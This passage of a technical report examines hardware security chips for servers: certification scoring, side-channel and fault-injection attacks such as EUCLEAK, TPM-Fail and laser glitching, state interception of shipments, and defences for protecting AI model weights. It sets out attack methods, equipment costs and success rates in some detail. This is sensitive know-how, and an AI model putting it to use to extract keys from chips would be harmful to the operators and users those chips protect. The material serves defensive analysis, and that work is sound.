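By this estimate, the attack is four points too easy for the AVA_VAN.5 certificates the chips held. Different assumptions change the total but probably not the result. Counting Roche as several experts during identification adds two points, and using the four-month step for time adds one, which makes 30. If instead someone automated the analysis and wrote instructions for a less expert attacker, exploitation would score three points lower, making the total 24. Roche's basic equipment cost about €10,000, which is on the border between two classes, and rating it as standard would subtract another four points.

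The score also falls after publication. Publication reveals that the practice card is a good substitute, so the card no longer earns points. After a date that the certification bodies choose, evaluators also stop counting the time and expertise spent inventing the method. The same chip can therefore pass in one year and fail a few years later.

### Explanations for the missed flaws

Laboratories have limited time to test each product. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, and one to three for a product built on a chip that already has a certificate. Roche and his colleagues needed several months just to find the leak in NXP's chip. But Infineon's chips went through about 80 evaluations, and even one month of testing for each would total more than six years. Lack of time explains why a single laboratory might miss EUCLEAK, but not why all of them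 did, unless most spent little of that time on the faulty code.

That is plausible because evaluators reuse earlier results. Under ENISA's rules, a laboratory testing a product built on a certified chip normally relies on the chip's earlier evaluation instead of repeating it. Janovsky and colleagues add that the same laboratory usually does a product's later evaluations. If it overlooked a mistake in the library the first time, it may have had little reason to look there again.

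Reusing a certified component in another product can also introduce flaws. Janovsky and colleagues describe the Athena IDProtect, a certified smart card that leaked its ECDSA keys through timing in much the same way as the TPMs. It contained a certified library with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast, and the documents warned that the fast set had no side-channel protection. The card's developers probably used the fast set by mistake.

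Secret designs are a weaker explanation, since evaluators can see much of what outsiders can't. When Infineon offered Roche a TPM with the corrected library, he declined to test it because he would not have had the source code. He left that to the evaluation laboratory, which does have access to it. Secrecy mostly prevents outside researchers from seeing what the laboratory tested or repeating its tests, because its methods, tools and results are usually confidential.

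A focus on known attacks probably mattered more for EUCLEAK. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this form of the Euclidean algorithm, and he quotes a 2020 paper that describes it as safe. ENISA's guide gives laboratories a minimum list of attacks to consider and encourages them to look for new ones. However, under the same guide, certification bodies and vendors should decline requests for special samples unless the laboratory has a specific attack in mind, which makes open-ended exploration harder.

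This explanation fails for the STMicroelectronics TPM. Researchers had published timing attacks on ECDSA by 2011, and the attack on the TPM needed only an ordinary computer. It would score about 18 points on the same tables, assuming an expert took more than a month to develop it and a proficient attacker could repeat it in less than a day. Even the AVA_VAN.3 grade built into EAL4 requires a chip to resist attacks that easy. The laboratory must have skipped the measurement, done it badly or misjudged the result, and the public documents don't show which.

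Vendors also choose and pay the laboratories, and Janovsky and colleagues argue that this gives laboratories an incentive to pass products that should fail. A vendor can challenge an attack's score before certification, although the certification body settles any disagreement. There is no public evidence that a laboratory knowingly passed a chip with any of these flaws.

A vendor can get a favourable result more simply by narrowing what the laboratory examines. Janovsky and colleagues cite a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to its local network. They also found a product that received fixes for three vulnerabilities three years after certification, even though all three were public before it was certified.

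### The case for certification

Defenders of these schemes can reply that a certificate doesn't prove a chip is secure. ENISA says its scoring is meant to express the total effort a successful attack would take. An evaluation that makes a chip harder to attack is useful, even if researchers break the chip years later.

There is some statistical support for this. Janovsky and colleagues found that, among certified products other than smart cards, those with higher AVA_VAN grades tended to have less severe vulnerabilities. The correlation was −0.34, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The grade was almost unrelated to the number of vulnerabilities. They left out smart cards because their makers rarely report flaws to the public database, so the result may not apply to security chips. The correlation also doesn't prove that the testing caused the difference, since different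 kinds of product tend to seek different grades.

The physical attacks in earlier sections also support the case for certification, since glitching AMD's uncertified security core took far cheaper equipment than reading keys from the certified chips. ROCA and TPM-Fail are the exceptions, because they let attackers recover keys from certified chips without a laboratory.

### Changes since 2024

In January 2024 the European Commission adopted the EUCC, an EU-wide certification scheme based on Common Criteria. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high", and "high" requires at least AVA_VAN.3. BSI explains that the law reserves certification at the high level for national authorities. The scheme requires vendors to assess newly discovered vulnerabilities in certified products, and authorities can withdraw a certificate. Certificates from BSI now carry an expiry date.

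Moghimi and colleagues called for evaluation that evolves continuously, and these rules partly provide it. The scoring has changed much less. The current version of ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) is dated December 2025, and its changes mostly clarify who may see a chip's most sensitive design information. Vendors still apply for certificates themselves and define what the laboratory tests.

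To deal with limited time, an industry working group at GlobalPlatform (2026) is also looking for ways to assess large, complex programs within a fixed budget, and to rate software flaws when the laboratory can't demonstrate an attack.

Infineon's chips continue to receive certificates. BSI (2026) certified a line of chips that Roche had listed as affected by EUCLEAK, at the EUCC high level with AVA_VAN.5. This is the seventh version of the line's certificate, and it covers the chips and software evaluated this time, not older versions already in use. Under the international recognition arrangement, other countries must accept it only up to EAL2.

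### What a buyer can infer when the attacker is a state

A buyer can reasonably conclude from an AVA_VAN.5 certificate that, when the chip was evaluated, a competent laboratory knew of no practical attack on that version that scored below 31 points. Harder attacks score higher, and a chip can pass even if the laboratory knows of a working attack that scores 31 or more. The public report will not describe such an attack in detail.

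An attack might take several experts more than a month to identify, using sensitive design documents and an instrument costing over €200,000. Identification would then score 21 points. If one expert with specialized equipment could repeat the attack within a week, exploitation would add 12. The chip would pass with a total of 33, even though an intelligence service could hire those experts, buy the instrument and perhaps get the documents from an insider. The scale has no grade above "High" for attackers with a state's resources.

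The total also doesn't show how hard the attack is to repeat on many servers. Exploitation scores 12 points in both this example and the EUCLEAK estimate, so one chip passes and the other fails only because of work that a state would do once.

A certificate can still help a server buyer rule out poor choices. The buyer can ask for the AVA_VAN grade instead of the EAL, check that the certificate covers the exact chip and library version in the server, and read the security target to see whether the evaluation covered key generation and signing. A chip that fails those checks may be open to attackers with far fewer resources than a state.

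## Which of these attacks could a state carry out against servers in a data centre, and at what cost?

A state could carry out any of the five attacks on hardware that still has the flaw. University groups, a small security company and independent researchers have already done so, and the most expensive set of instruments cost about $12,000. A state would find it harder to reach the servers and, for some of the attacks, to repeat the work on each one.

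### The five attacks side by side

| Attack | Access needed | Time with the device | Equipment cost | Repeat for each machine? | Traces | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | The public key | None | Up to $40,305 of rented computing per 2,048-bit key | Yes, for each key | None | An RSA private key |
| TPM-Fail | Software on the machine, or a nearby network connection | 4 to 80 minutes as administrator, about 5 hours over the network | An ordinary computer | Yes, but a program can do it | Signing requests, perhaps in logs | An ECDSA private key |
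| Titan Security Key | The opened token | About 10 hours | $12,000 | Yes, for each key | A damaged or repaired case | The private key for one account |
| AMD Secure Processor | The opened server | Up to 7 hours for a new processor, then usually under an hour | About $42 | Yes to control a server, no to forge reports | Wiring and altered flash memory, if left in place | Virtual machines' memory and endorsement keys |
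| Apple T2 | A USB-C port | Brief, with the case closed | A charger-sized device | Yes, and again after each restart | None in the chip after a restart | Control of the start-up process |

ROCA and TPM-Fail are the easiest to use on a large scale. An attacker with its own computers could factor ten thousand weak keys for at most $9.4 million in electricity, and could run TPM-Fail on ten thousand compromised servers at once. Glitching ten thousand AMD servers at seven hours each would take one workbench about eight years, but glitching a single purchased processor can be enough to forge attestation reports.

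None of the five is a ready-made attack on a new server. Chip makers have corrected the flaws behind ROCA and TPM-Fail. The Titan attack targets security tokens, and the T2 attack targets Macs, few of which are used as servers. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the AMD glitch on Zen 4 or Zen 5 servers. A state would have to find a similar weakness in current chips. The table is more useful as a guide to how little a small team needed to exploit a weakness once it had found one.

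### Intercepted shipments

Leaked documents show that at least one state has intercepted server hardware on its way to the customer. A manager at the US National Security Agency (NSA) described the practice in an internal newsletter article, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (June 2010). According to the article, the agency diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location. Staff there installed "beacon implants", which later contact the agency over the network, then repackaged the devices and sent them on.

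One shipment was going to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. Its beacon made contact after several months, and the NSA used the device to explore the network. The agency found that Syria's mobile phone network ran over the same backbone and began collecting call records.

Photographs in a newsletter showed NSA staff opening a box from the network equipment maker Cisco. Cisco replied in *Customer Recommendations* that the newsletter contained no information about specific Cisco products. According to Schneier's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015), Cisco was shipping equipment to fake addresses by March 2015 to make interception harder.

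The newsletter doesn't mention extracting keys from security chips, but it is a small inference that people who can open a server, add a device and repackage it could also attach the equipment for a voltage glitch and copy the chip's permanent secrets.

### Government research on Apple chips and TPMs

Other leaked documents show that US agencies were looking for ways to get keys out of chips. The Intercept (2015) reported on a secret annual CIA-sponsored conference where researchers presented attacks on the protections in commercial electronics.

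A 2010 conference abstract in The Intercept's *TPM Vulnerabilities to Power Analysis and An Exposed Exploit to Bitlocker* (2015) describes attacks that used power measurements to target RSA keys in TPMs from five manufacturers. The researchers also promised results for extracting a key from electromagnetic signals while the TPM was still on the motherboard, and they had a new attack that needed only one recorded trace. They wrote that with a TPM's private key, they could alter the expected measurements in sealed data. In a case study, they changed BitLocker's records so that software would not detect a modified BIOS.

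If the results were as good as the abstract suggests, government researchers were reading keys from TPMs in assembled computers 14 years before Roche looked for the EUCLEAK leak in a TPM on a development board. But the abstract omits the names of the five manufacturers, how long the measurements took, and whether any of the computers was a server. The Intercept wrote that the researchers could extract BitLocker's encryption keys, but Schneier (2015) points out in *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?* that the source document is much less definite.

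Two talks in 2011 were about extracting the Group ID (GID) key from Apple's A4 processor, used in the iPhone 4. The key is the same in every device with that processor and protects Apple's start-up code, so analysts who had it could decrypt the code and search for flaws. One team, in *Differential Power Analysis on the Apple A4 Processor*, took power and electromagnetic measurements on a working phone. The other team was taking the chip apart. According to its abstract, published by The Intercept as *Secure Key Extraction by Physical De-Processing of Apple's A4 Processor* (2015), the talk would report only on progress in locating the key. The Intercept found nothing in the documents about how successful the attacks on Apple's encryption were.

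The documents show that a state paid for research on these chips and intercepted servers in transit, but not that it combined the two to attack a data centre.

### Other ways to reach a server

A state has several other routes, and the table shows what each would offer in an attack on a security chip. Its entries are inferences from the attacks in earlier sections, not records of known operations.

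| Route | What the attacker gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the same model | Unlimited time, and chips to destroy | The chip doesn't contain the target's own keys |
| Supplier or repair firm | Servers before delivery, or faulty boards with their processors | Finding the machines that matter |
| Insider | The working server in its rack | Little time alone with it |
| Seizure | The server and its encrypted drives | The owner knows, and can revoke its keys |
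| Discarded parts | Genuine processors with their permanent secrets | The keys may no longer have valid certificates |

Buying the same model of server is the only route that needs no cover story. The state can practise the attack on it, then send a technician to the target with a small device and a short list of instructions.

A state can also exploit a supplier without touching the hardware. According to The Intercept, the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, broke into the internal networks of Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, and stole huge numbers of the keys that protect phone calls. A state that broke into the factory systems Infineon uses to generate endorsement keys for its TPMs might be able to copy the keys in bulk, if the process exposed them.

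Location matters more for seizure than for any other route. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists armed break-ins and military takeover among the ways to reach protected systems. It adds that companies will find it much harder to protect themselves in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home.

### Laser attacks on the RP2350

For more money, an attacker can use a laser to disturb a few transistors instead of the whole chip. Light of the right wavelength frees electric charges in silicon, so a transistor that should be off briefly conducts. Metal wiring covers the front of a chip, so attackers usually open the package from the back and use infrared light, which passes through silicon.

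In August 2024, Raspberry Pi invited the public to break the RP2350, its inexpensive microcontroller with secure boot and built-in glitch detectors. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen et al.) describes five successful attacks on locked chips, using voltage, electromagnetic and laser faults. The laser attack came from courk, an independent researcher who built the equipment from scratch and bypassed secure boot with a single fault (*Laser Fault Injection on a Budget*, 2025).

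Raspberry Pi addressed several of the findings and released a revised chip, the A4. In September 2026, Ledger Donjon, the security team at Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, also broke that version. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (Ledger Donjon, 2026) puts the cost of the laboratory equipment at about $250,000.

The team attacked the chip's debugging connection, which lets an outside computer read memory and control the processor. They had permanently disabled this connection and set the glitch detectors to maximum sensitivity, but the RP2350 has a register that allows trusted software to turn debugging back on. The team found the register with a special microscope that detects the faint light given off by working transistors. They then fired laser pulses at two nearby points to change the bits that restored access. After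 a reset, they read a secret from permanent memory before the chip's firmware could lock it.

The two laser attacks don't show how much harder the A4 is to break, because they targeted different functions. They show that an individual with home-built equipment can do some of what a well-funded laboratory does. The laboratory's extra money paid for a way to find where on the chip to aim the laser, which matters when an attacker doesn't know the layout.

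Ledger Donjon had to remove part of the package, solder the chip to a special board and replace a broken ground connection with copper wire. Nobody could do that to a server's chip during a delivery and leave the machine looking normal. Laser attacks therefore suit chips the attacker can keep, particularly if a key from one chip works elsewhere.

Security certification doesn't rule out such attacks. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* describes an attack on a cryptocurrency card whose chip was certified to EAL6+. One laser pulse disrupted a check in the card's firmware and let the team set a new password. The equipment again cost about $250,000, and the team needed a long time to prepare. Ledger has a commercial interest in the result because it competes with Tangem, but the reported flaw is specific and the cards can't be updated.

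Some designs limit the damage. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes using a laser to make the chip accept unauthorised firmware, but the attack did not break the hardware that stores the chip's secrets. Tropic Square, which makes the TROPIC01 and publishes its design, confirmed that the firmware flaw affects every production chip in use. If a server's root of trust failed in this way, an attacker could run code on it but not copy its keys.

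### Reading and rewiring a chip with an ion beam

*Black-Box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory* distinguishes invasive attacks from non-invasive and semi-invasive ones. Invasive attacks make direct contact with a chip's circuits. The main tool is a focused ion beam, which fires charged atoms at a spot far narrower than a hair and can drill through the chip's layers to a buried wire. With a suitable gas in the chamber, the beam can also deposit metal to form a small contact pad on that wire. The attacker can then touch the pad with a needle to read the data passing through the wire, which is called probing. The attacker can also edit the circuit by cutting one wire and joining others, for example to disconnect an alarm. Secure chips often have a mesh of wires on top that triggers an alarm if someone cuts it, but a skilled operator may be able to route a new connection around the hole.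 The work is slow and can destroy the chip, so it makes most sense for a secret that many chips share.

### Automating the search for a working fault

Money can also replace some of the skill, such as the manual tuning that each AMD processor needed. *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and three colleagues, 2026) presents software that learns from each failed attempt. All five researchers work for Keysight, which sells test equipment.

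An ordinary search for attack settings records only whether each attempt succeeded. GlitchLab also uses how an attempt failed. It takes a normal run as a sign that the disturbance was too weak, and a crash as a sign that it was too strong. One of its two methods repeatedly narrows the range of settings between those outcomes. The other predicts the results of new settings from past attempts.

The researchers ran each method ten times on each of three programs, using three training boards of the same model. These are the median results for the first useful fault:

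| Program attacked | Narrowing method | Prediction method |
|---|---|---|
| AES encryption | 25 attempts, 2.7 seconds | 52 attempts, 5.2 seconds |
| A counting loop | 50 attempts, 2.2 seconds | 94 attempts, 4.1 seconds |
| A password check | 698 attempts, 34 seconds | 3,188 attempts, 142 seconds |

For the password check, a useful fault meant the board accepted a wrong password. For AES, it meant the kind of incorrect result that lets an attacker work out the key by established methods.

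The times leave out the work of finding roughly when to disturb the chip. That work also accounts for part of GlitchLab's advantage over older search software, which had to search a much wider range of moments. In a test of this step, the language model Grok 4.6 ranked the likely moments in two sets of AES measurements. The right one turned up after 18 and 84 attempts, compared with 129 and 205 using a standard statistical ranking.

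Hossain and colleagues haven't shown that the methods work on other chips. A server processor also takes longer to reset than a training board. At the three seconds per attempt that AMD's processors needed, 698 attempts would take about 35 minutes. That would be usefully shorter than the AMD researchers' search, which took up to six hours, but it would not raise the success rate of a difficult fault. The methods would help an agency most if it had few experts and had to prepare attacks on many different chips.

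### AI model weights as a target

The servers that train and run advanced AI models are an obvious target for this much effort. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. But running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The owner also can't revoke stolen weights the way they could revoke a stolen key.

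RAND's report defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware for the most critical protections. It recommends confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. This helps against an intruder who controls the server's software, but it makes the root of trust more valuable to attack. A state that can forge an attestation report may receive the decryption key, though it would still need a copy of the encrypted weights.

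For SL5, RAND adds protection against advanced side-channel attacks, regular inspections of devices and mathematical verification of key hardware. In 2024, RAND considered this level impossible to achieve. The experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Side-channel attacks were among the most disputed threats.

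*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the highest security level. It assumes an attacker with about 1,000 people working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion. A $250,000 laser laboratory would take 0.025 percent of $1 billion. The draft calls for AI processors that protect the weights even under physical attack, whereas the makers of current commercial processors exclude physical attacks from their threat models. It also warns that some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell processors depend on the server's main processor, from which the TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys.

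RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic than the 2024 report. It concludes that operators can build SL5 facilities now with proven technology, but only to run trained models, with fixed software, few outside connections and restricted physical access, which is not how most data centres work. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research group IAPS, warns that the AI data centres now being built are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes both capable states and sophisticated insiders among the expected attackers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft study from the US government's NIST, examines the threats and the gaps in current protection.

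### Would a state choose an easier method?

A state that wants model weights may have no reason to break a security chip. The chip's key doesn't contain the weights, so an attacker who has it still needs some way to reach them. The state could instead send phishing emails to engineers, pay an employee or use an unknown software flaw. The Gemalto case supports this, because the agencies took the keys from the company's network instead of extracting them from SIM cards. So does the Syrian case, where an implant gave the NSA what it wanted. RAND's experts also generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

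However, public cases are a poor guide to how often states attack chips. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A successful key extraction would be especially hard to discover. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that states don't attack chips.

Software flaws also have the disadvantage that vendors can fix them. The A4 researchers gave this as a reason for their work, writing that US intelligence depended on "a very small number of security flaws", many of them public, which Apple eventually fixed. A key built into a chip can remain useful for as long as people use the chip.

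Once a state has developed an attack, reusing it costs far less than the original work, as RAND points out. According to The Intercept, a secret US budget gave one project $35 million in 2012 for attacks on commercial security products. The project had more than 200 staff and planned to have new capabilities against 50 products by the end of 2013. That works out at roughly $700,000 per product, but the estimate is crude because the project had other work and the budget and the target cover different years.

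A chip attack is most likely to be worth that cost when one key is useful against many machines. The A4's shared key was attractive for this reason, and the same reasoning applies where a verifier accepts reports from any genuine processor.

A physical attack may also be worthwhile where easier methods don't work. Phishing is much less useful against a network with no outside connections, but a state could still tamper with new servers before they are delivered. An intruder who already controls a server's software may need the chip's key to hide that control from a remote verifier. Police or soldiers who seize a switched-off server may find its drives encrypted and its administrators unwilling to help.

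In an ordinary company where dozens of employees can copy the weights through normal software, bribing one of them would be cheaper than the laboratory and would give the state the weights directly.

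## Which design and operating choices limit the damage when a security chip is broken?

Defences inside a security chip make it harder to break, but researchers have found ways around many of them. An operator therefore also needs keys that stop being useful to an attacker after a repair, and records that show when someone has opened, swapped or copied a chip.

### Hiding the secret while the chip computes

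Constant-time code, which takes the same time to run whatever the secret is, stops leaks like TPM-Fail but does not hide its individual steps from a probe or from someone recording the signals on the memory wires.

Masking splits a secret x into random parts, such as a random number m and the difference x − m, and the chip works on each part separately. Either part alone looks random, so an attacker has to measure both and combine them, and the noise in the two measurements makes that much harder. The protection depends on the mask having enough randomness, and Infineon's 32-bit mask in the EUCLEAK case had too little.

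In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 to anyone who could extract the key from its RP2350 microcontroller's masked implementation of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. Almost six months later nobody had won, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. The company then made the attack easier by turning off a second defence, which randomises the order of operations, and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. In its own tests, the company could distinguish a key of all zeros from a key of all ones, but could not narrow down a realistic key by much. These results are encouraging, although a state that could extract the key would have no reason to claim the prize.

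### Glitch detectors and repeated checks

A glitch detector is a circuit that halts the chip when it senses an abnormal voltage. Raspberry Pi hired the security company Hextree to test the RP2350's detectors. At their highest sensitivity, the detectors caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to leave an attack feasible, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge results are in* (2025). Electromagnetic pulses got past the detectors more easily. Muench (2025) explains that each detector measures at one place on the chip, while a pulse can disturb a small area somewhere else.

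Another defence is to repeat a check, which works well against single faults. The attack on AMD's boot ROM needed one error at one comparison, so a chip that compares twice should force the attacker to cause two errors. *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026) describes encryption software in which one fault could bypass authentication. After its developers added redundant comparisons, the software safely handled all 2,678 faults they simulated, though each trial contained only one fault.

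In *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023) tested what happens when an attacker can cause several faults. They built a device called μ-Glitch and used it on four microcontrollers that keep secrets in a protected part of memory. The two from NXP also require the start-up code to write an important security setting twice. They had to make four faults succeed during a single start to open the protected memory on those two chips.

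Designers had considered this impractical because the search seemed too large. If each fault has 1,000 possible timings, four faults have a trillion combinations. The researchers instead searched for each fault separately, which means only 4,000 timings in this example, and then combined the results. They could do this because they could tell which protection had failed on each attempt. An attacker can get the same information by practising on another chip of the same model.

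| Faults that succeeded in one start | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| The first | 45.1% |
| The first two | 2.5% |
| The first three | 0.23% |
| All four | 0.0003% |

The last figure is three successes in a million attempts, which took a day and a half, or about half a day per success. Finding the right timings took another eight hours on average, for a total of less than a day.

Saß and colleagues suggest random delays as a defense against fault attacks. If the chip waits between zero and nine clock cycles before each of two protected operations, an attacker has a one in ten chance of timing each fault correctly and a one in a hundred chance of getting both. With four operations, the chance would fall by a factor of 10,000, and an attack that takes half a day would take almost 14 years.

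That estimate assumes the attacker can't measure the delays. The RP2350 has random delays too, and Hextree found it could measure them through a side channel. Hextree also defeated one of the chip's memory protections with two electromagnetic faults. Afterwards Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well the chip's detectors work and how hard it is to cause several faults when the timing is uncertain.

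Two-fault attacks have since reached a mass-market product. In March 2026, Markus Gaasedelen showed that two successive voltage glitches could take over the boot ROM of Microsoft's Xbox One, which had resisted public attacks for more than a decade, according to TechSpot. One glitch stopped the chip from setting up memory protection, and the other diverted execution to data he controlled. Schneier (2026) reports in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* that Gaasedelen says Microsoft cannot patch the flaw.

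A stronger form of repetition runs the same check on two separate circuits and compares the results. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) notes that the cost mostly limits this to safety-critical processors, such as those in aircraft. OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines*, written for an open security chip design, warn that an attack called SIFA can bypass both redundancy and detectors. The attacker learns about a key from the attempts in which a fault changed nothing, so the chip has no error to detect.

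### Small boot ROMs, and ways to correct them

Every feature in a boot ROM is another place for a mistake. The RP2350's ROM offers several kinds of restart, including one that runs code at a chosen address without checking a signature. Only trusted software should be able to request this restart, but one attacker triggered it by causing a fault during an ordinary restart request. The code that carried out the request lacked the fault protection used in the code that received it.

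Raspberry Pi had also given owners fuses that permanently turn off particular boot features. Setting one fuse blocks this attack. Setting another blocks Hextree's double fault but also disables firmware updates over USB. Later revisions of the chip protect against four of the five published attacks, according to Muench, but owners of the first version can use only the fuses.

If a chip reserves fuses for small ROM patches, an attacker might also be able to write a patch of their own, so any patch has to be visible. CHIPS Alliance requires chips with its Caliptra root of trust to record any patch before the main firmware starts, and verifiers can then check for it in attestation reports.

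### Keys that change with the firmware

If an attacker does get in, the next question is how long the stolen key remains useful. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, derives a chip's keys from the code it runs. *Mjolnir* (2026), a study that uses AI agents to look for flaws in root-of-trust firmware, points out that modified firmware therefore receives different keys. In Caliptra the derivation works like this:

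1. The hardware reads a secret unique to the chip, derives a first value from it, and erases the secret before any firmware runs.
2. The boot ROM mixes that value with a hash of the first firmware stage and with the chip's security state, including whether debugging is on. The result is the first stage's secret.
3. The first stage mixes its own secret with a hash of the main firmware, and passes on only the result.

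An attacker who exploits a bug in the main firmware gets the keys for that version. The corrected version has a different hash and therefore different keys, which the attacker can't compute without the first stage's secret. Caliptra's main firmware handles more than 100 commands, so its designers have to expect bugs.

A hash of the code is harder to falsify than the version number that AMD's keys depend on, but a fault in the hashing step could still falsify it. In courk's laser attack on the RP2350, the boot ROM hashed a genuine program and then ran a different one. On a chip with DICE, the same fault would give the attacker's program the genuine program's keys.

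TPMs have had a similar option since version 1.84 of their standard, published in March 2025. A TPM normally relies on its firmware to report its own version, which proves little if an attacker has taken over the firmware. With "firmware-limited keys", a lower layer such as the TPM's bootloader can vouch for the firmware instead. Trusted Computing Group describes an endorsement key of this type that changes automatically when the owner patches the TPM. If an attacker reinstalls the old firmware, the old key comes back, and a verifier that requires the new key will reject the machine. TPM makers don't have to support the feature, so buyers should ask for it.

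Changing keys creates work for the operator. A server may keep its disk key in a separate TPM that releases it only when Caliptra can use a particular signing key. A firmware update followed by a restart changes that signing key, so the disk stays locked unless the TPM has been prepared for the new one. Caliptra can calculate the next public key so that the server can prepare the TPM before restarting, but only if the new version of Caliptra's own firmware is already running.

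If a server installs firmware updates without restarting, malicious code from an earlier version may have left something behind. Caliptra keeps a running hash of every firmware version since power-on. A verifier can use this hash to reject a server that briefly ran a known bad version, even if the server now runs a good one.

### Secrets that belong to one chip and one owner

CHIPS Alliance assumes that any secret built into the chip's design, and so shared by every copy, will lose all its value within a number of quarters. A thief in the supply chain can cut open one chip to read the secret, and the loss of a single part won't alarm anyone.

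Fuses hold the secrets unique to each chip, and the Caliptra specification calls for fuses that an attacker can read only by destroying the chip. The attacker would then have to deliver a counterfeit in its place. The security company IOActive has tested antifuses, the type of fuse in the RP2350. Its researchers used a focused ion beam to read the combined value of each pair of neighbouring bits, but they can't yet read each bit separately. Raspberry Pi suggests storing every bit next to its opposite, so that this method gives the same reading for every pair.

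Caliptra also lets the owner add a secret after delivery. The chip has two 16-byte slots for this, and nobody can change a slot once it is full. At the next restart, the chip derives a new identity from the factory secret and the owner's secret. Someone who copied the factory secret during shipping can't calculate the new identity. This mainly protects the first owner, because a second-hand buyer may find both slots full.

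### Being able to change algorithms

A mathematical advance could weaken an algorithm in every chip that relies on it, even if the chips themselves are sound. The Trusted Computing Group treats changing algorithms as ongoing work, not a single migration.

An operator should find out in advance which algorithms its servers could switch to. Version 1.85 of the TPM standard, from March 2026, adds post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, but TPMs made to earlier versions may never support them. A boot ROM can check signatures only with the algorithms built into it, so if those are broken, the owner needs new hardware.

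Caliptra's ROM can check two signatures on firmware, one elliptic-curve and one post-quantum (ML-DSA or LMS). An attacker then has to break both the elliptic-curve scheme and the post-quantum one to forge firmware.

Switching to a new algorithm is also easier before the old one fails. The Trusted Computing Group describes how an owner can use a TPM's old RSA key to authenticate a new elliptic-curve key in the same chip, and it expects the later move to post-quantum keys to be similar. Once attackers can forge signatures or decrypt with the old key, it can no longer authenticate the new one, so the owner has to visit each server or trust that nobody interfered.

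### What Caliptra and OpenTitan cover

Caliptra and OpenTitan are both open designs, so buyers can read which physical attacks the designers considered. OpenTitan can be a separate chip or part of a larger one, and its list is longer:

| Attack | Caliptra | OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|
| Power and electromagnetic measurements from outside the package | Covered | Covered |
| Voltage and electromagnetic faults from outside the package | Covered | Covered |
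| Lasers and other attacks that need an opened package | Excluded | Covered |
| Access during manufacturing | Partly left to the chip maker | Covered |

"Covered" means that the designers considered the attack, but a finished chip may still be vulnerable. Caliptra's specification strongly recommends countermeasures against faults and side channels, but leaves the physical design, analogue circuits and certification to the company that builds Caliptra into its processor. Many of its defences against glitching rely on "environmental monitoring" (sensors for conditions such as voltage), which is largely that company's job. Two processors with the same Caliptra code could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist the attack on AMD. NCC Group (2023) included the soundness of the fault countermeasures in its audit of Caliptra, but an audit of the shared design can't show how each product's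 power supply behaves.

OpenTitan's *Lightweight Threat Model* also includes attacks that combine side-channel measurements with faults. The project has more than 230 tests for side channels and faults, which its partners run on programmable chips before manufacture and again on the finished silicon. Outside laboratories can use the same tests, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan's physical security testing framework*. AVA_VAN.5 is the project's goal and doesn't certify any particular chip, so a buyer should still ask for the chip's own certificate.

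Openness has already let outsiders find a weakness in Caliptra's plans for post-quantum signatures. Its Adams Bridge circuit computes ML-DSA signatures, and the slowest part of that process is a calculation in eight layers. Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware*, found that the circuit masks only one of these layers. In the others, it shuffles the order of operations. A full shuffle of 64 operations would have about 2²⁹⁶ orders, but the circuit only picks a random starting point, which leaves 64.

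They also simulated a standard leakage test, which compares signals from fixed and random inputs. A score above 4.5 normally counts as a leak, and the part with the masked layer scored 13.2 after 10,000 measurements with each kind of input. The measurement also included an unmasked layer, which may have caused the leak. An earlier version of their paper reported a pass, but they corrected it after finding a mistake in the test inputs. They did not recover a key from the circuit.

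Others reached similar conclusions. *Machine-Checked Cardinality Bounds for Masked Barrett Reduction* (2026) confirms that masking is on in only the first of four rounds. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) lists two studies of the circuit's first release. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh published a working power-analysis attack, and Saarinen found that the design doesn't split the signing key into random parts.

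Caliptra's designers can argue that it takes up less than one square millimetre of a large processor, whose other activity would mask the signal an attacker needs to measure. They require side-channel defences only against "extremely resourceful attackers", but a state fits that description. A verifier can limit the damage by checking both signatures on each Caliptra certificate, since an attacker who has only the ML-DSA key can't produce the elliptic-curve signature.

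### When a second root of trust helps

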